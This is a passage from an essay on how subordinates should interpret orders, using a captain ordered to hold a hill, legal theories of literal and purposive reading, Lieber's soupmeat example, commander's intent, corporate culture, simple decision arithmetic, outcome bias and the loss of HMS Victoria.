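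A superior has good reason to delegate one goal and not the others. The battalion commander weighed his hopes of promotion against his soldiers' lives, and much else the captain knows nothing about, before he gave the order to protect a crossing. If the captain weighs those interests again, he has to guess how much each one matters to the commander. He can also justify almost anything by citing an interest the commander didn't delegate, since most people want many things.

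### The case for reading orders literally

Some legal theorists think that a subordinate should often follow the words of an instruction without considering the purpose behind them. Those who hold the strongest version of this view accept that following the words will sometimes lead to bad results, and their argument doesn't depend on the words being a reliable guide to the purpose.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that something is a rule only if it still has force in cases where it doesn't serve its aim. Consider a ban on bringing vehicles into a park, an example Posner also mentions. The aim may be peace and safety, but the ban also covers a working tank that a veterans' organisation wants to install as a war memorial. If the park attendant may admit any vehicle that does no harm, he is applying the aim directly, and the ban is only a guide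 to what usually causes harm. People make rules in Schauer's sense to deny discretion to those who apply them, either because they expect poor judgement or because they want somebody else to make the decision.

Invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose a hundred captains receive orders to hold hills, and the orders turn out to be right in ninety cases and wrong in ten. If every captain obeys, ten orders fail. Now let each captain judge for himself. They correct eight of the ten bad orders, which is impressive, but they also abandon fifteen of the ninety hills they should have held. Now seventeen orders fail. The captains judged correctly more than four times in five and still did worse than if they had not judged at all. (Experiments with officers have measured how often subordinates really misread what their superiors want.)

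Justice Antonin Scalia had a related worry about judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he often argued that any method other than following the text would leave them less constrained and more likely to decide by personal preference.

Schauer's argument works well for a rule that thousands of attendants, clerks or sentries will apply. It is weaker for the captain, because a commander can tell him which orders to follow whatever happens and leave him discretion over the rest. Ten orders in a hundred may be bad across all hills, but the share must be far higher where the plan has visibly failed and the captain has watched the whole enemy column leave the road. The German conditions for departure work partly by keeping captains from using their judgement in the ninety ordinary cases. If a commander did intend to deny the captain any discretion, he would have ordered him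 to stay on the hill even with the ford in mind, so asking what he would have wanted also leads to the literal reading.

A defender of literal reading can reply that the captain is already exercising discretion when he asks whether he has any. Scott Shapiro's *Legality* (2011) deals with this problem. According to Schauer's *The Best Laid Plans* (2010), Shapiro thinks that law is a form of social planning and draws on Michael Bratman's philosophy of plans. Shapiro accepts that nobody can plan for everything, and writes that a plan's creators "necessarily delegate a certain degree of interpretive freedom to their audience" (quoted in a Law & Liberty review).

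How much freedom planners give interpreters depends on what Shapiro calls the economy of trust, the distribution of trust on which the plan rests. Crocker (2011) notes in *Whom Should You Trust* that this makes people's competence and character central to interpretation. Shapiro uses the idea against Ronald Dworkin, who wanted judges to read the law as a single coherent set of principles. According to a review in Berfrois, Shapiro replies that the American system grew out of distrust of officials' competence and character, so judges aren't entitled to use a method that assumes a lot of trust in both. He also thinks interpreters should have more freedom when the planners were working together than when they were rivals.

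A captain can also be competent without having good character, or the reverse. A skilful but ambitious captain can probably tell a feint from a real attack, but he might talk himself into raiding the guns. A loyal beginner would never go after the guns, but he might abandon the hill because of three scout cars. The battalion commander could sensibly let the first judge the facts but keep him strictly to the crossing, and tell the second to stay put unless he gets a message. Neither captain can work out how much he should be trusted by examining himself, because the captains who deserve the least trust are often the most confident.

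This is the best argument for caution, but it supports matching the captain's freedom to how far he is trusted, which calls for literal reading only when trust is lowest. The captain can also check his guess against the commander's past behavior. A commander who explains his intent two levels up, and who praised a lieutenant last month for moving a roadblock on his own initiative, has shown that he expects initiative. If he reprimanded the captain for improvising last week, the captain should stay closer to the words of the order. The amount of detail in an order is less informative, because a commander may give exact instructions out of distrust or just because he is thorough.

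The last objection is that some orders have no single purpose. Posner grants that many statutes look like compromises between groups with selfish aims that they don't admit to. If one group wanted a broad law and another wanted none, the narrow law that passed was their compromise. A judge who extends it to serve "its purpose" gives the first group something it failed to win. The judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook therefore proposed that courts declare a statute inapplicable unless it expressly addresses the matter or gives judges the power to develop the law. The Constitution makes legislation hard to pass, and he thinks judges get around this when they enforce a law's spirit as well as its letter.

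Military orders can be compromises too. Suppose the brigade's staff wanted the hill held all night to protect a neighbouring unit, the battalion commander wanted his company back by three in the afternoon, and they settled on dark. "Until dark" then doesn't stand for "until we are across" or any other condition, and if the captain adjusts it, he favours one side without having heard either side's reasons.

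Posner replies that institutions act with a purpose, so a document can have a purpose even if the people who approved it had different motives. He also thinks Easterbrook's approach would leave much legislation obsolete within a few years, because legislators are no better than anyone else at foreseeing the future. He similarly argues in The New Republic's *Scalia's Legal Reasoning is Incoherent* that a judge thwarts the legislature by refusing to apply a statute to an unforeseen case that fits its aim but not its text.

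Yet Posner himself defends the limits that legislators write into statutes. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the Supreme Court let the survivor of a longshoreman, killed aboard a ship docked in Florida, sue the shipowner. It relied partly on the Death on the High Seas Act, which gave such a right for deaths much farther from shore. Posner complains that the Court in effect struck the word "High" from the Act's title. If courts do this, a legislator who wants a limited law may vote against it, fearing that judges will drop the limits. A battalion commander would have the same trouble if his captains disregarded every restriction, because he could no longer limit his orders.

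When an order is a compromise, the captain should therefore be careful about its limits, but he can still act on whatever the parties both wanted. Neither the brigade's staff nor the battalion commander wanted the enemy on the bridge, so both would have sent him to the ford. If darkness fell early, they would disagree about whether he should stay, so he would have more reason to follow the agreed wording or ask. He needs to know that the order was a compromise, so a commander who has made one should tell him.

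### Literal obedience as a way of stopping work

Reading instructions literally is less safe than it may seem, because a subordinate who does exactly as he is told can still do harm. The economist Herbert Simon observed in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that following the rules to the letter is a favourite way of slowing down work in labour disputes. An essay in The New York Review of Books explains that when employees "work to rule", they obey the rules that managers and union leaders have agreed on, and production slows drastically because those rules are usually so far from the realities of the job.

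In the standard economic account, employees accept orders because they have agreed to do so for pay. Simon (1991) argues that this doesn't explain why so many of them ordinarily do more than the minimum, or why they would try to increase their firm's profits when they make the decisions left to them. If employees did only what their instructions required, the firm would always operate as it does during a work-to-rule.

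Workers who work to rule know that their managers want something else, and they follow the wording of their instructions to withhold it. Schauer's park attendant is doing something different when he turns away the tank, because the park's managers accepted in advance that the ban would sometimes produce a silly result, and they may well prefer that to an attendant who makes exceptions. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell the two apart. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi include "sub help" among the mismatches between what a superior delegates and the help he receives. A captain who sits in a well-dug trench and watches the column cross the ford has given his commander less than the commander asked for, even though he has carried out every word of the order.

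The captain need not be resentful or lazy to stay in his position. If the battalion commander has punished other captains for leaving theirs, this one has learned to stay, and the commander will find it hard to complain. The trenches are where the commander wanted them, the machine guns still cover the road, and it is not yet dark.

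## What shared knowledge of duties supplies

The captain knows far more about what his commander wants than the order contains. He knows how soldiers usually hold a hill, which of his duties come first, and what no officer may do, and his commander is relying on him to know these things.

### The servant and the housemaid

Francis Lieber, a German-born political writer who taught for many years in South Carolina, gave an everyday example of such knowledge in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839). A housekeeper hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". To carry out the order, the servant has to fill in eight things that she has not said:

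1. He should go at once, or as soon as he has finished his other work. If it is evening, he should go the next day at the usual hour.
2. The money is for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the kind and cut of meat that this household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, and not to one that is needlessly far away.
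6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should bring the meat home without adding anything unpleasant or harmful to it.
8. The meat is for the family, not for him.

Lieber thought it would not help the housekeeper to give all eight instructions, because each would need further ones. She would have to explain what a fair price is and how far is too far. He mentions nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he tries so hard to be clear that he never manages to ask for food.

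A coroner's jury had a similar problem after a boiler explosion killed Andrew Brown, a fireman on the Thames steamer *Victoria*, in 1838. Its written finding described the boiler, the fire that heated it, ten gallons of scalding water and half a bushel of burning cinders, but gave neither the time of the explosion nor the time of Brown's death. The judges ruled the finding defective because of these omissions. The jury had written that Brown died "instantly", but the judges thought this could mean he died the next day.

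Soifer (1995) reports in *Facts, Things, and the Orphans of Girard College* that Lieber considered "good faith and common sense" indispensable for applying any rule of interpretation to practical life. But common sense isn't enough for the third item on the list, because a sensible stranger would not know which cut this household puts in its soup.

Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, gives two reasons why the order usually seems plain. The housekeeper and the servant make the same assumptions, and those assumptions stay true while he carries it out. Either condition can fail without the other. If the butcher has closed, they still agree about what she wanted, and the servant can probably find another suitable butcher. If the servant comes from a house that made soup from oxtail and this one uses shin, he may bring home the wrong meat even though the shop is open. When the enemy column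 turns towards the ford, an assumption behind the hill order stops being true. The captain is well placed to respond if he and his commander still share the other assumptions.

Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949) describes an imaginary court that must decide whether trapped cave explorers committed murder when they killed and ate one of their companions. One judge, Foster, would acquit them because he thinks courts should read a statute in light of its purpose. He observes that even the stupidest housemaid can correct an order to "peel the soup and skim the potatoes". If her master shouts to her to "drop everything and come running" while she is pulling the baby out of the rain barrel, she knows that he hasn't thought of such a case.

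The master's order, unlike the soup order, contains no slip of the tongue. If the housemaid were polishing the silver, he would want her to drop it. His order has a limit because she already had a duty to keep the baby alive, and nobody in the house would expect a shout from another room to cancel that duty. Once the baby is safe, she should still come running. Legal theorists call a rule defeasible if it normally holds but has exceptions that nobody has listed. *Fuller's Fairness*, from the University of Virginia's law school, describes Fuller's essay as an important contribution to the study of such rules.

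Knowledge of standing duties can guide a subordinate even when he doesn't know the purpose of an order. A housemaid, for example, doesn't need to know why her master is calling. A captain who tries to work out what his commander would have ordered, however, has to know the purpose of his original orders.

### What the captain needn't be told

Some of this knowledge fixes the meaning of words. "Soupmeat" means whatever the household uses it to mean. The captain's order to "cover the road with machine guns" would puzzle a civilian, but any officer knows to place the guns where they can fire on the road. If the battalion's standing orders define "dark" as the end of evening twilight, an officer told to leave at dark knows not to leave at sunset.

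Lieber had to interpret a word this way in 1833, when he planned a school in Philadelphia that Stephen Girard had endowed in his will for "poor white male orphan children". According to Soifer, Lieber took "orphan" to mean a fatherless child, as he thought people generally did, so a boy whose mother was alive could attend.

The captain also knows the usual way of doing things and can follow it when nobody has told him how, as the servant does by going to the family's butcher. The captain posts sentries and tells the companies on either side where he is, although neither task is in his order. This knowledge is most useful at the ford, where he has no instructions. He can place his machine guns to fire along the far bank and send a few soldiers to watch the track to the bridge, as he has done in exercises. A commander who hears only that the company has gone to the ford can then judge fairly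 well what it is doing there.

Specific instructions override usual methods. If the housekeeper says "try the new butcher today", the servant should do so. If the battalion normally defends from the slope behind a hill but the commander has ordered trenches on the crest, the captain should dig on the crest or ask whether the commander means it.

A subordinate also has to know which duties come first, as the housemaid does. If the captain has a standing order to lose no ammunition, but his company has more boxes than it can carry to the ford in forty minutes, he should leave some behind, and he can be confident that his commander would agree. He also has four wounded soldiers who cannot march. The bridge comes before the wounded, so he shouldn't keep the whole company on the hill for their sake. But he must still do what he can for them, so he leaves a medic and a few stretcher-bearers.

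Other actions are ruled out, however useful they might be. The servant may not poison the meat or eat it himself. Suppose refugees are camping near the track, and the captain could protect the bridge by driving them in front of the column to stop it. His order doesn't forbid this, but the laws of war do, and no commander should have to say so.

In the earlier notation, A(p) is the set of actions that would serve a purpose p. Call the set of forbidden actions F. The captain may then choose only from

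A(p) \ F,

which means the actions that serve the purpose, minus the forbidden ones. As he moves from the hill to the bridge, the crossing and the campaign, A(p) grows and takes in worse actions as well as better ones. F stays the same. A subordinate who reasons from a broad purpose therefore has more need of F than one who is digging a trench where his commander told him to.

### Explicit and implicit intent

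Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, researchers at Canada's defence research agency, distinguish between a commander's explicit and implicit intent. Explicit intent is what he states, for example in the written paragraph that American orders contain. Implicit intent is what he wants but leaves unsaid because he expects training, custom and role to supply it.

In their foreword to Stouffer and Farley (2008), *Command Intent*, Pigeau and McCann write that when they asked about the state of the science of command in 1994, they found researchers working almost entirely on information and communication systems. They then spent a year with military commanders, who liked such systems but thought human skills were much more important. The commanders wanted to know how to convey intent and how to be sure that others had inferred it correctly. They rarely asked whether intent mattered.

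Stewart (2006), in *Mission command*, a report for the same Canadian agency, builds on their definition of common intent. It consists of explicit intent plus whatever implicit intent is relevant to the operation:

C = E + I

Only part of what two officers share counts towards I at any moment. The captain and his commander may agree exactly on how to inspect a barracks, but that doesn't help them at the ford. Stewart adds a threshold for C, below which the risk of the unit doing the wrong thing becomes unacceptable.

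Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs a C of at least 8 to act safely. In one battalion the commander says little, so E is 4, but the officers have trained together for years and can draw on an I of up to 9. In another the commander gives detailed orders, so E is 8, but the officers can draw on an I of at most 3. On an ordinary day both have enough. Then the column turns, the radios fail and most of what the commanders said no longer applies, so E falls to 1 in both battalions. The first can still reach a C of 10, but the second can reach only 4.

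Nobody knows how to measure intent in units like these, and Pigeau and McCann themselves ask whether it can be measured at all. Stewart's scenarios are also theoretical, but they plausibly suggest that the first commander can switch to detailed orders for an afternoon if the risks require it and his radio works, while the second can't switch the other way because his captains lack the several years of shared training it requires. Stewart calls the ability to change how one commands "elasticity". He thinks it lasts only a limited time even in the first battalion, which should return to its normal way of working before its performance suffers.

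Pigeau and McCann trace implicit intent to three sources: shared knowledge, comparable reasoning ability, and shared commitment and motivation. A captain who lacked the shared knowledge might not know that columns can cross at fords of that depth. One who lacked comparable reasoning ability might know this but not connect the column's turn with the danger to the bridge. One who lacked the shared commitment and motivation might see the danger but go after the enemy's guns instead.

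Doctrine contributes mainly to shared knowledge by giving officers the same terms and standard methods. Training lets a commander watch how his captains reason under pressure and correct them. Serving together shows the commander and his captains what each cares about, including things neither would think to say. For example, a commander who abandons an exercise to look for one missing soldier shows his captains that finding the soldier matters more to him than finishing the exercise.

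Stewart describes the growth of implicit intent as a circular process. The army must first let people use their initiative, then visibly reward them for it and avoid punishing their inevitable mistakes. As they learn from acting and from their superiors' reactions, implicit intent grows, and the army can safely allow more initiative. This is slow and expensive, and it depends on trust, which is fragile. An army that centralises its decisions needs a large planning staff, but it can train everyone else faster and more cheaply. Stewart openly defends mission command, but his account gives a poor country or a hastily raised army a reason to choose detailed orders.

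### Kreps on principles for the unforeseen

Firms have a similar difficulty with their employees, which the economist David Kreps examined in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). According to Itoh's summary of the argument in *A Retrospective* (2016), an employer and an employee who expect to work together for years cannot write a contract that covers everything that might happen. They leave many decisions until the need arises, and usually give the employer the authority to make them.

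The employee then has to trust the employer not to abuse this authority. He has some reason to, because an employer known for treating people fairly would lose a valuable reputation by cheating him. Even a manager who will soon leave has a stake in the firm's reputation, which is why Kreps attaches the reputation to the firm and not to its managers.

Reputation works only if people can tell whether the employer has acted fairly. That is difficult when something happens that nobody foresaw, because the two sides never agreed on what would be fair. Kreps's solution is a principle that both sides know beforehand. It acts as a focal point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

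Suppose a factory is known for cutting everyone's hours before it dismisses anyone. A flood then closes half the building. No contract mentions floods, but the workers can predict shorter hours and see whether the managers stick to the principle. For Kreps, corporate culture is partly such a principle and partly the way people learn it. It covers "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". Both managers and subordinates need to know the principle, so that managers can apply it faithfully and subordinates can check that they do.

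Kreps mainly considers how subordinates predict their superiors, which is the reverse of the captain's main problem. But the captain has to make this prediction too. Before he leaves the hill, he will wonder what happens to him if the column's move proves to be a feint. If the battalion is known for backing officers who make honest mistakes, he can expect it to back him, although nobody has discussed the ford. Camerer and Vepsalainen (1988) come closer to his main problem in *The Economic Efficiency of Corporate Culture*, where they define culture as a set of broad, tacitly understood rules that tell employees what to do in circumstances nobody could have imagined.

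Keeping people's trust in the principle can mean following it even when it gives a worse result. The factory's managers may find that closing one department would be cheaper than cutting everyone's hours, and kinder to most of the workers. But if they close it, the workers can't easily tell whether the exception was justified or just convenient, and may stop believing in the principle. So the managers have a reason to follow it anyway. Likewise, the battalion commander may have to defend a captain whose decision was honest but foolish.

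A vaguer principle would give the managers more discretion, but it would be harder for the workers to tell whether the managers had followed it. "Look after your people", for example, applies to almost any event, so two people can sincerely disagree about whether the managers have honoured it.

Kreps wrote that economists still needed a framework for dealing with the unforeseen. Itoh notes that Kreps later built a formal model in which a person reveals that she expects surprises by preferring to keep her options open. A commander who holds a company in reserve without being able to say what it is for has this kind of preference.

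### Crémer on culture as shared knowledge

*Corporate Culture* (Crémer, 1993) treats the cognitive side of culture as knowledge that the members of an organisation share. Kreps argues that a principle is valuable because it lets people trust each other. But shared knowledge would be valuable even among people who trusted each other completely, because they have limited time to learn and explain things.

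Suppose the captain and the battalion commander spent an afternoon last week walking along the river together. The captain can now radio "they're going for the old ford", and the commander knows where it is, how deep the water is and where the track leads. Without the walk, the captain would need several minutes to explain all this, and the commander might still misunderstand him. The walk shortens every later message about that stretch of river. If the radio fails, the captain can still act on what they both know.

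A simple sum, which is not Crémer's own model, shows one cost. Suppose n officers each have T days for training and spend s of those days learning the same things. Each spends the rest on a subject that none of the others studies. Measured in days of study, the group as a whole then knows

D = s + n(T − s).

If four captains have ten days each to study, D is 10 when they study everything together. If they share four days and specialise for six, D rises to 28, and the battalion gains someone who understands bridges and someone who understands mines. Each extra shared day reduces D by n − 1 days, which is three in this case. The right balance depends on the work, since captains whose companies must fight side by side need more shared knowledge than captains who will each hold a separate valley.

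*Culture Clash*, an article in Management Science, argues that shared beliefs and values lead to more delegation, less monitoring, faster coordination and more communication, but also to less experimentation and less gathering of information. A manager who believes that an employee sees things as she does has less reason to monitor him, and two people who already agree have less reason to check whether they are right.

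### Assumptions that only one side makes

People can be wrong about what knowledge they share. Girard's will barred every "ecclesiastic, missionary, or minister" from working at his school or visiting it. In Soifer's account, Lieber read this as a ban on the rival dogmas of the churches, not on religion. He argued that the will also required the school to teach morals, and that Girard knew perfectly well that nobody could teach them to the young without religion.

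Lieber may have been right about what most Americans believed in 1833. But Girard had barred clergymen from the grounds, so he is unlikely to have agreed with most Americans about religion. Lieber treated his own belief as something everybody knew, including Girard, who had died and could not correct him.

The problem is harder to notice when two people follow the same practice for different reasons. All the judges in Fuller's imaginary court know that killing in self-defence is not murder. Foster thinks this is because no law could deter someone fighting for his life. He would also excuse the starving explorers, since the law could not have deterred them either. His colleague Tatting learned at law school that a person who defends himself acts on instinct and so doesn't kill "willfully", which the statute requires for murder. This explanation doesn't cover the explorers, who discussed their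 plan for hours. The two judges could have sat together for years without discovering that their reasons differed.

Officers can also misunderstand the purpose of a shared practice. Suppose every company in a battalion leaves a few soldiers behind when it gives up a position. The commander thinks they are there to watch the enemy, but the captain thinks they are there to make the position look occupied. When the captain moves to the ford, he leaves three soldiers on the hill with plenty of firewood to keep fires burning but no radio to report what they see. A backbrief would probably not have revealed the misunderstanding, because both men would have said "leave a few soldiers behind."

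The danger is greater when people come from different organisations. *Culture Clash* is about mergers between firms that each agree internally but differ from each other. In *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm*, Gorton and Zentefis (2020) argue that firms exist because a shared culture sometimes organises work better than detailed contracts can. They also use their model to explain why some mergers fail. In his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's book, Colonel Bernd Horn warns that mission command may not suit subordinates who are inexperienced or who come from some coalition partners. Experiments have found that even officers from one army can disagree about its doctrinal terms.

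*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that lack this background. In its example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group, too many for her to check. A human assistant would pick up the group's "role-typical commitments" from colleagues, such as writing to collaborators in a way that protects the group's standing. The paper argues that software has no such professional upbringing, so the leader must write the commitments down before it starts work, along with rules, limits and the conditions under which it should refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Lieber's difficulty with the soupmeat applies here too, because somebody still has to interpret what she writes. The paper may also understate what the software starts with,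 since a language model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably picked up how assistants usually behave, though not what this group's collaborators expect.

### Conflicting roles and bad customs

Shared knowledge of duties can also bring people into conflict. Suppose an engineer lieutenant is waiting at a bridge with explosives during a retreat. He has learned that a retreating army should not leave the enemy a usable bridge, while the captain has learned to keep a crossing open until the last soldier is over. If the enemy gets close while one company still has to cross, each can follow his training exactly and prevent the other from doing his job. Neither has learned which duty comes first, so someone who commands them both needs to decide, preferably before the enemy arrives.

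The housemaid's case is easy because everyone in the house would put the baby first. If she were minding the mistress's soup when the master called, her general knowledge of a housemaid's duties might not settle whom to obey. Tatting raises a similar objection to Foster's reading of the murder statute. Judges have said that criminal law serves retribution and rehabilitation as well as deterrence, and he asks what a court should do when a statute has many purposes or people dispute them. Foster's comparison with the housemaid makes his conclusion look more obvious than it is.

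Customs can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose every company in the battalion digs in along the crest of a hill because a respected colonel once insisted on it. Soldiers on a crest stand out against the sky, and the enemy's gunners can easily see where their shells land. The slope behind the crest might be safer, but no captain tries it, so the battalion never finds out. This is the loss of experimentation that *Culture Clash* predicts. Similarly, a servant who always goes to the family's butcher may not notice that the one across the street now sells better meat for less.

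Such customs are hard to remove by order. Gorton and Zentefis offer an explanation of why corporate cultures are hard to change, and Stewart warns armies against imposing a new command doctrine from above without checking that it suits their culture and abilities. Captains who read in a new manual that they should consider the slope behind the hill will probably keep digging along the crest if their commander expects to find them there.

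The same thing can happen to the list of forbidden actions, with much worse results. If a company mistreats its prisoners and no senior officer objects, a new lieutenant may conclude that his superiors want it done but would rather not say so. He is inferring what they want without being told, as Foster thought a good servant should. His commander can prevent this only by stating and enforcing the rule against mistreatment, which the commander may have thought everybody knew.

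## Choosing between obeying, asking and acting

The captain may know his commander's purpose and his own duties well and still be unsure whether the column is really heading for the ford. He then has to choose whether to stay, ask or leave, and he doesn't know which is right. Simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on.

### How sure the captain must be

Suppose the plan has failed, so obeying it achieves nothing and is worth 0. A correct departure gains G and a mistaken one loses H. If p is the chance that the captain's departure is correct, acting is worth on average

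pG − (1 − p)H.

This is more than 0, and acting beats obeying, when

p > H / (G + H).

Let G be 10 and H be 30, because a company caught marching in the open loses more than a company at the ford saves. The captain then needs p to be above 30/40, or 0.75. If he is 85 per cent sure, the expected value of acting is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4, so he should go. Only the ratio of H to G affects the threshold. If H and G are equal, he needs only to be more likely right than wrong.

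Following a failed plan can do harm, as with an attack on a crest that the enemy already holds. If obeying causes a loss of L, the threshold falls to (H − L)/(G + H). With L at 6, the captain needs to be only 60 per cent sure.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the captain radios the battalion commander, who knows the right departure from the plan and will name it. The answer arrives in time with probability r, in which case the battalion gains G. Otherwise the chance has passed and it gains nothing, so asking is worth rG.

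If r is 0.3, asking is worth 3, which is less than the 4 he gets by acting, so he should act. If r is 0.6, asking is worth 6, so he should ask. Asking and acting are worth the same when r is 0.4.

This assumes that the plan has certainly failed and that the captain is unsure only about what to do instead. If the column may be feinting, the commander may answer "stay", which is worth 0, and asking is worth only rpG. This is 2.55 when r is 0.3 and 5.1 when r is 0.6, so the captain's decisions don't change.

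The commander may also answer wrongly, since he can't see the column. If his answers are right nine times in ten, an answer that arrives in time is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Even with r at 0.6, asking is then worth only 3.6. The captain can make a right answer more likely by reporting what he sees instead of just asking for permission.

He can often both ask and act, because he has to choose only when waiting for an answer would use up the time he needs to act. On the hill, he has ten minutes before he needs to march. If he sends his message at once and marches when the ten minutes are up, he gains 10 if the answer comes and 4 if it doesn't. With a 0.3 chance of an answer in that time, this is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, more than he would get from only asking or only acting.

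### Steps he can take back

If a mistake loses 5 instead of 30, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 5/15, or about 0.33. A captain who is 85 per cent sure now gains 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 5 = 7.75 on average by acting, which is better than asking even when r is 0.6.

A mistake usually does less harm when somebody can undo it. If the captain reports his move as he starts, the commander may be able to turn him round. Suppose the commander catches a mistaken march nine times in ten. A march he catches does a harm of 2, in tired soldiers and lost time, and one he misses does the full 30. H is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8.

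In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe what they call contingent delegation. The subordinate may start a project without approval, and the superior can review it later and stop it. Stopping it causes a loss, so the superior does so only when carrying on would cause a larger one. The subordinate has more freedom than one who must ask first, but less than one who can't be overruled.

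A step that is easy to reverse often achieves less. The captain might send one platoon to the ford and keep the rest on the hill until he is sure. If this cuts H to 5 and secures at least 5.6 of the possible 10, it is better than moving the whole company, which is worth 4. If one platoon couldn't delay a column at all, the step would be safe but useless. The London fur dealers had an easier choice because cold storage was both reversible and good enough.

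### When the captain bears the blame

The captain may also think about his career. Suppose a successful departure gains him praise worth 1, a failed one loses him his company, worth 9, and obeying loses him nothing, even if the bridge falls. Departing then benefits him only if p is above 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9, while it benefits the army if p is above 0.75.

At 85 per cent, leaving is worth 4 to the army but 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 to him, so he stays on the hill, and nobody can easily blame him.

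The army can correct this by reducing the penalty for an honest failure from 9 to 3, which lowers his threshold to 0.75. Adding a penalty of 1.5 for staying with a failed plan would have the same effect. The German manual of 1933 took this second approach by ranking failure to act as worse than the wrong action. An army can also make him too willing to act. If the reward for success were 9 and the penalty for failure were 1, he would leave the hill on a one-in-ten chance of success.

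Fear of blame also leads captains to ask needless questions. A captain who expects to lose 0.5 by leaving will prefer to ask, however unlikely a timely answer is, because he loses nothing by asking and someone else then has to decide. If every captain in the battalion does this, the commander has more messages to answer and r falls for all of them.

### Judging decisions by their results

A superior could set fair penalties if he judged each decision by what the subordinate knew at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people failed to judge decisions this way.

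In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions. In one case, a man of 55 had chest pains. An operation would relieve them and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

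The experimenters asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had given better ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but the outcomes had influenced the ratings all four gave.

The third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so a bad outcome was no evidence of an oversight. A death on the operating table, by contrast, might suggest that the physician had overlooked something, which could be a defence of the students' judgments. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome of the gamble mattered even when he turned it down, as people rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 when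 it would have won. A captain who stays on the hill can expect to be judged in a similar way, and will look wiser if the column turns out to have been feinting.

The fifth experiment tested whether people would trust someone with another decision. The 111 participants imagined that a fellow student was drawing cards for both of them, and that a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. In two versions, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards. The student who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than the one who won both, but participants trusted the winner more. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the student choose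 again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. Two of their experiments gave this some support, but it didn't explain the whole effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their first experiment with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found the bias again.

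The participants were mostly students judging imaginary cases, and the effects were often modest. In the fourth experiment, which included only ratings from people who thought outcomes shouldn't count, a good outcome added about 3 points on a 60-point scale. A commander who has lost a bridge has stronger feelings about the result, but he may also judge more carefully.

The commander also has a legitimate reason to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Commanders are often in this position. Here, only the captain saw the column, which is one more reason for him to report promptly.

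### Orders that merely look wrong

Unlike the hill order, which visibly failed, some orders look like mistakes to a subordinate from the start. Suppose that just as the column turns, the battalion commander radios, "Keep your company away from the ford." He may have confused the ford with another place, or he may have mined it and been too busy to say so.

The captain can use Bayes' rule, which combines how common each explanation is with how well it accounts for what he sees. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders from this commander, 20 are mistaken and 980 are sound. Of the 20 mistaken orders, 18 look wrong to the captain. Of the 980 sound ones, 49 also look wrong to him, because he doesn't know the reasons for them. He has therefore received 67 orders that look wrong, and the chance that any one of them really is wrong is

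18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27.

The captain catches nine in ten of the commander's mistakes, but the commander makes so few that nearly three in four of the orders that look wrong to the captain are sound. With G at 10 and H at 30, a 27 per cent chance that an order is wrong is too low to justify disobeying it, so the captain should ask.

Suppose the captain asks, "Do you mean the ford by the track?" and the commander says yes. If the commander notices four in five of his own slips when questioned, he confirms on average only 3.6 of the 18 mistaken orders, along with all 49 sound ones. The chance that a confirmed order is mistaken falls to 3.6/52.6, or about 7 per cent. But if he says yes without thinking and notices only one slip in ten, he confirms 16.2 mistaken orders and the chance is still about 25 per cent. The captain learns much less from a confirmation if the commander doesn't reconsider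 the order first.

### The loss of HMS Victoria

On 22 June 1893 a British fleet under Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon was steaming off Lebanon in two columns about 1,200 yards apart. Tryon led one column in the battleship *Victoria*, and Rear-Admiral Albert Markham led the other in the *Camperdown*. Tryon ordered the columns to turn 180 degrees towards each other, which was meant to leave them 400 yards apart. But each column needed at least 800 yards to turn. According to Naval Gazing's *The Loss of HMS Victoria*, they should have started 2,000 yards apart.

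Tryon had chances to notice that the columns would be too close together. According to *The Recent Naval Disaster*, a newspaper report from that July, a staff officer advised him to put them eight cables apart (a cable is about 200 yards), and he agreed. The signal that then went up was for six cables. When someone told Tryon this, he replied "let it remain". Even eight cables would have left no gap between the columns after the turn.

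According to the Navy General Board, a naval history site, the court martial could conclude only that Tryon was at fault and had perhaps confused the tactical radius of a turn with its tactical diameter. The distances fit this explanation, because if each column had needed only 400 yards to turn, half the true figure, columns starting 1,200 yards apart would have finished with exactly the 400-yard gap he wanted.

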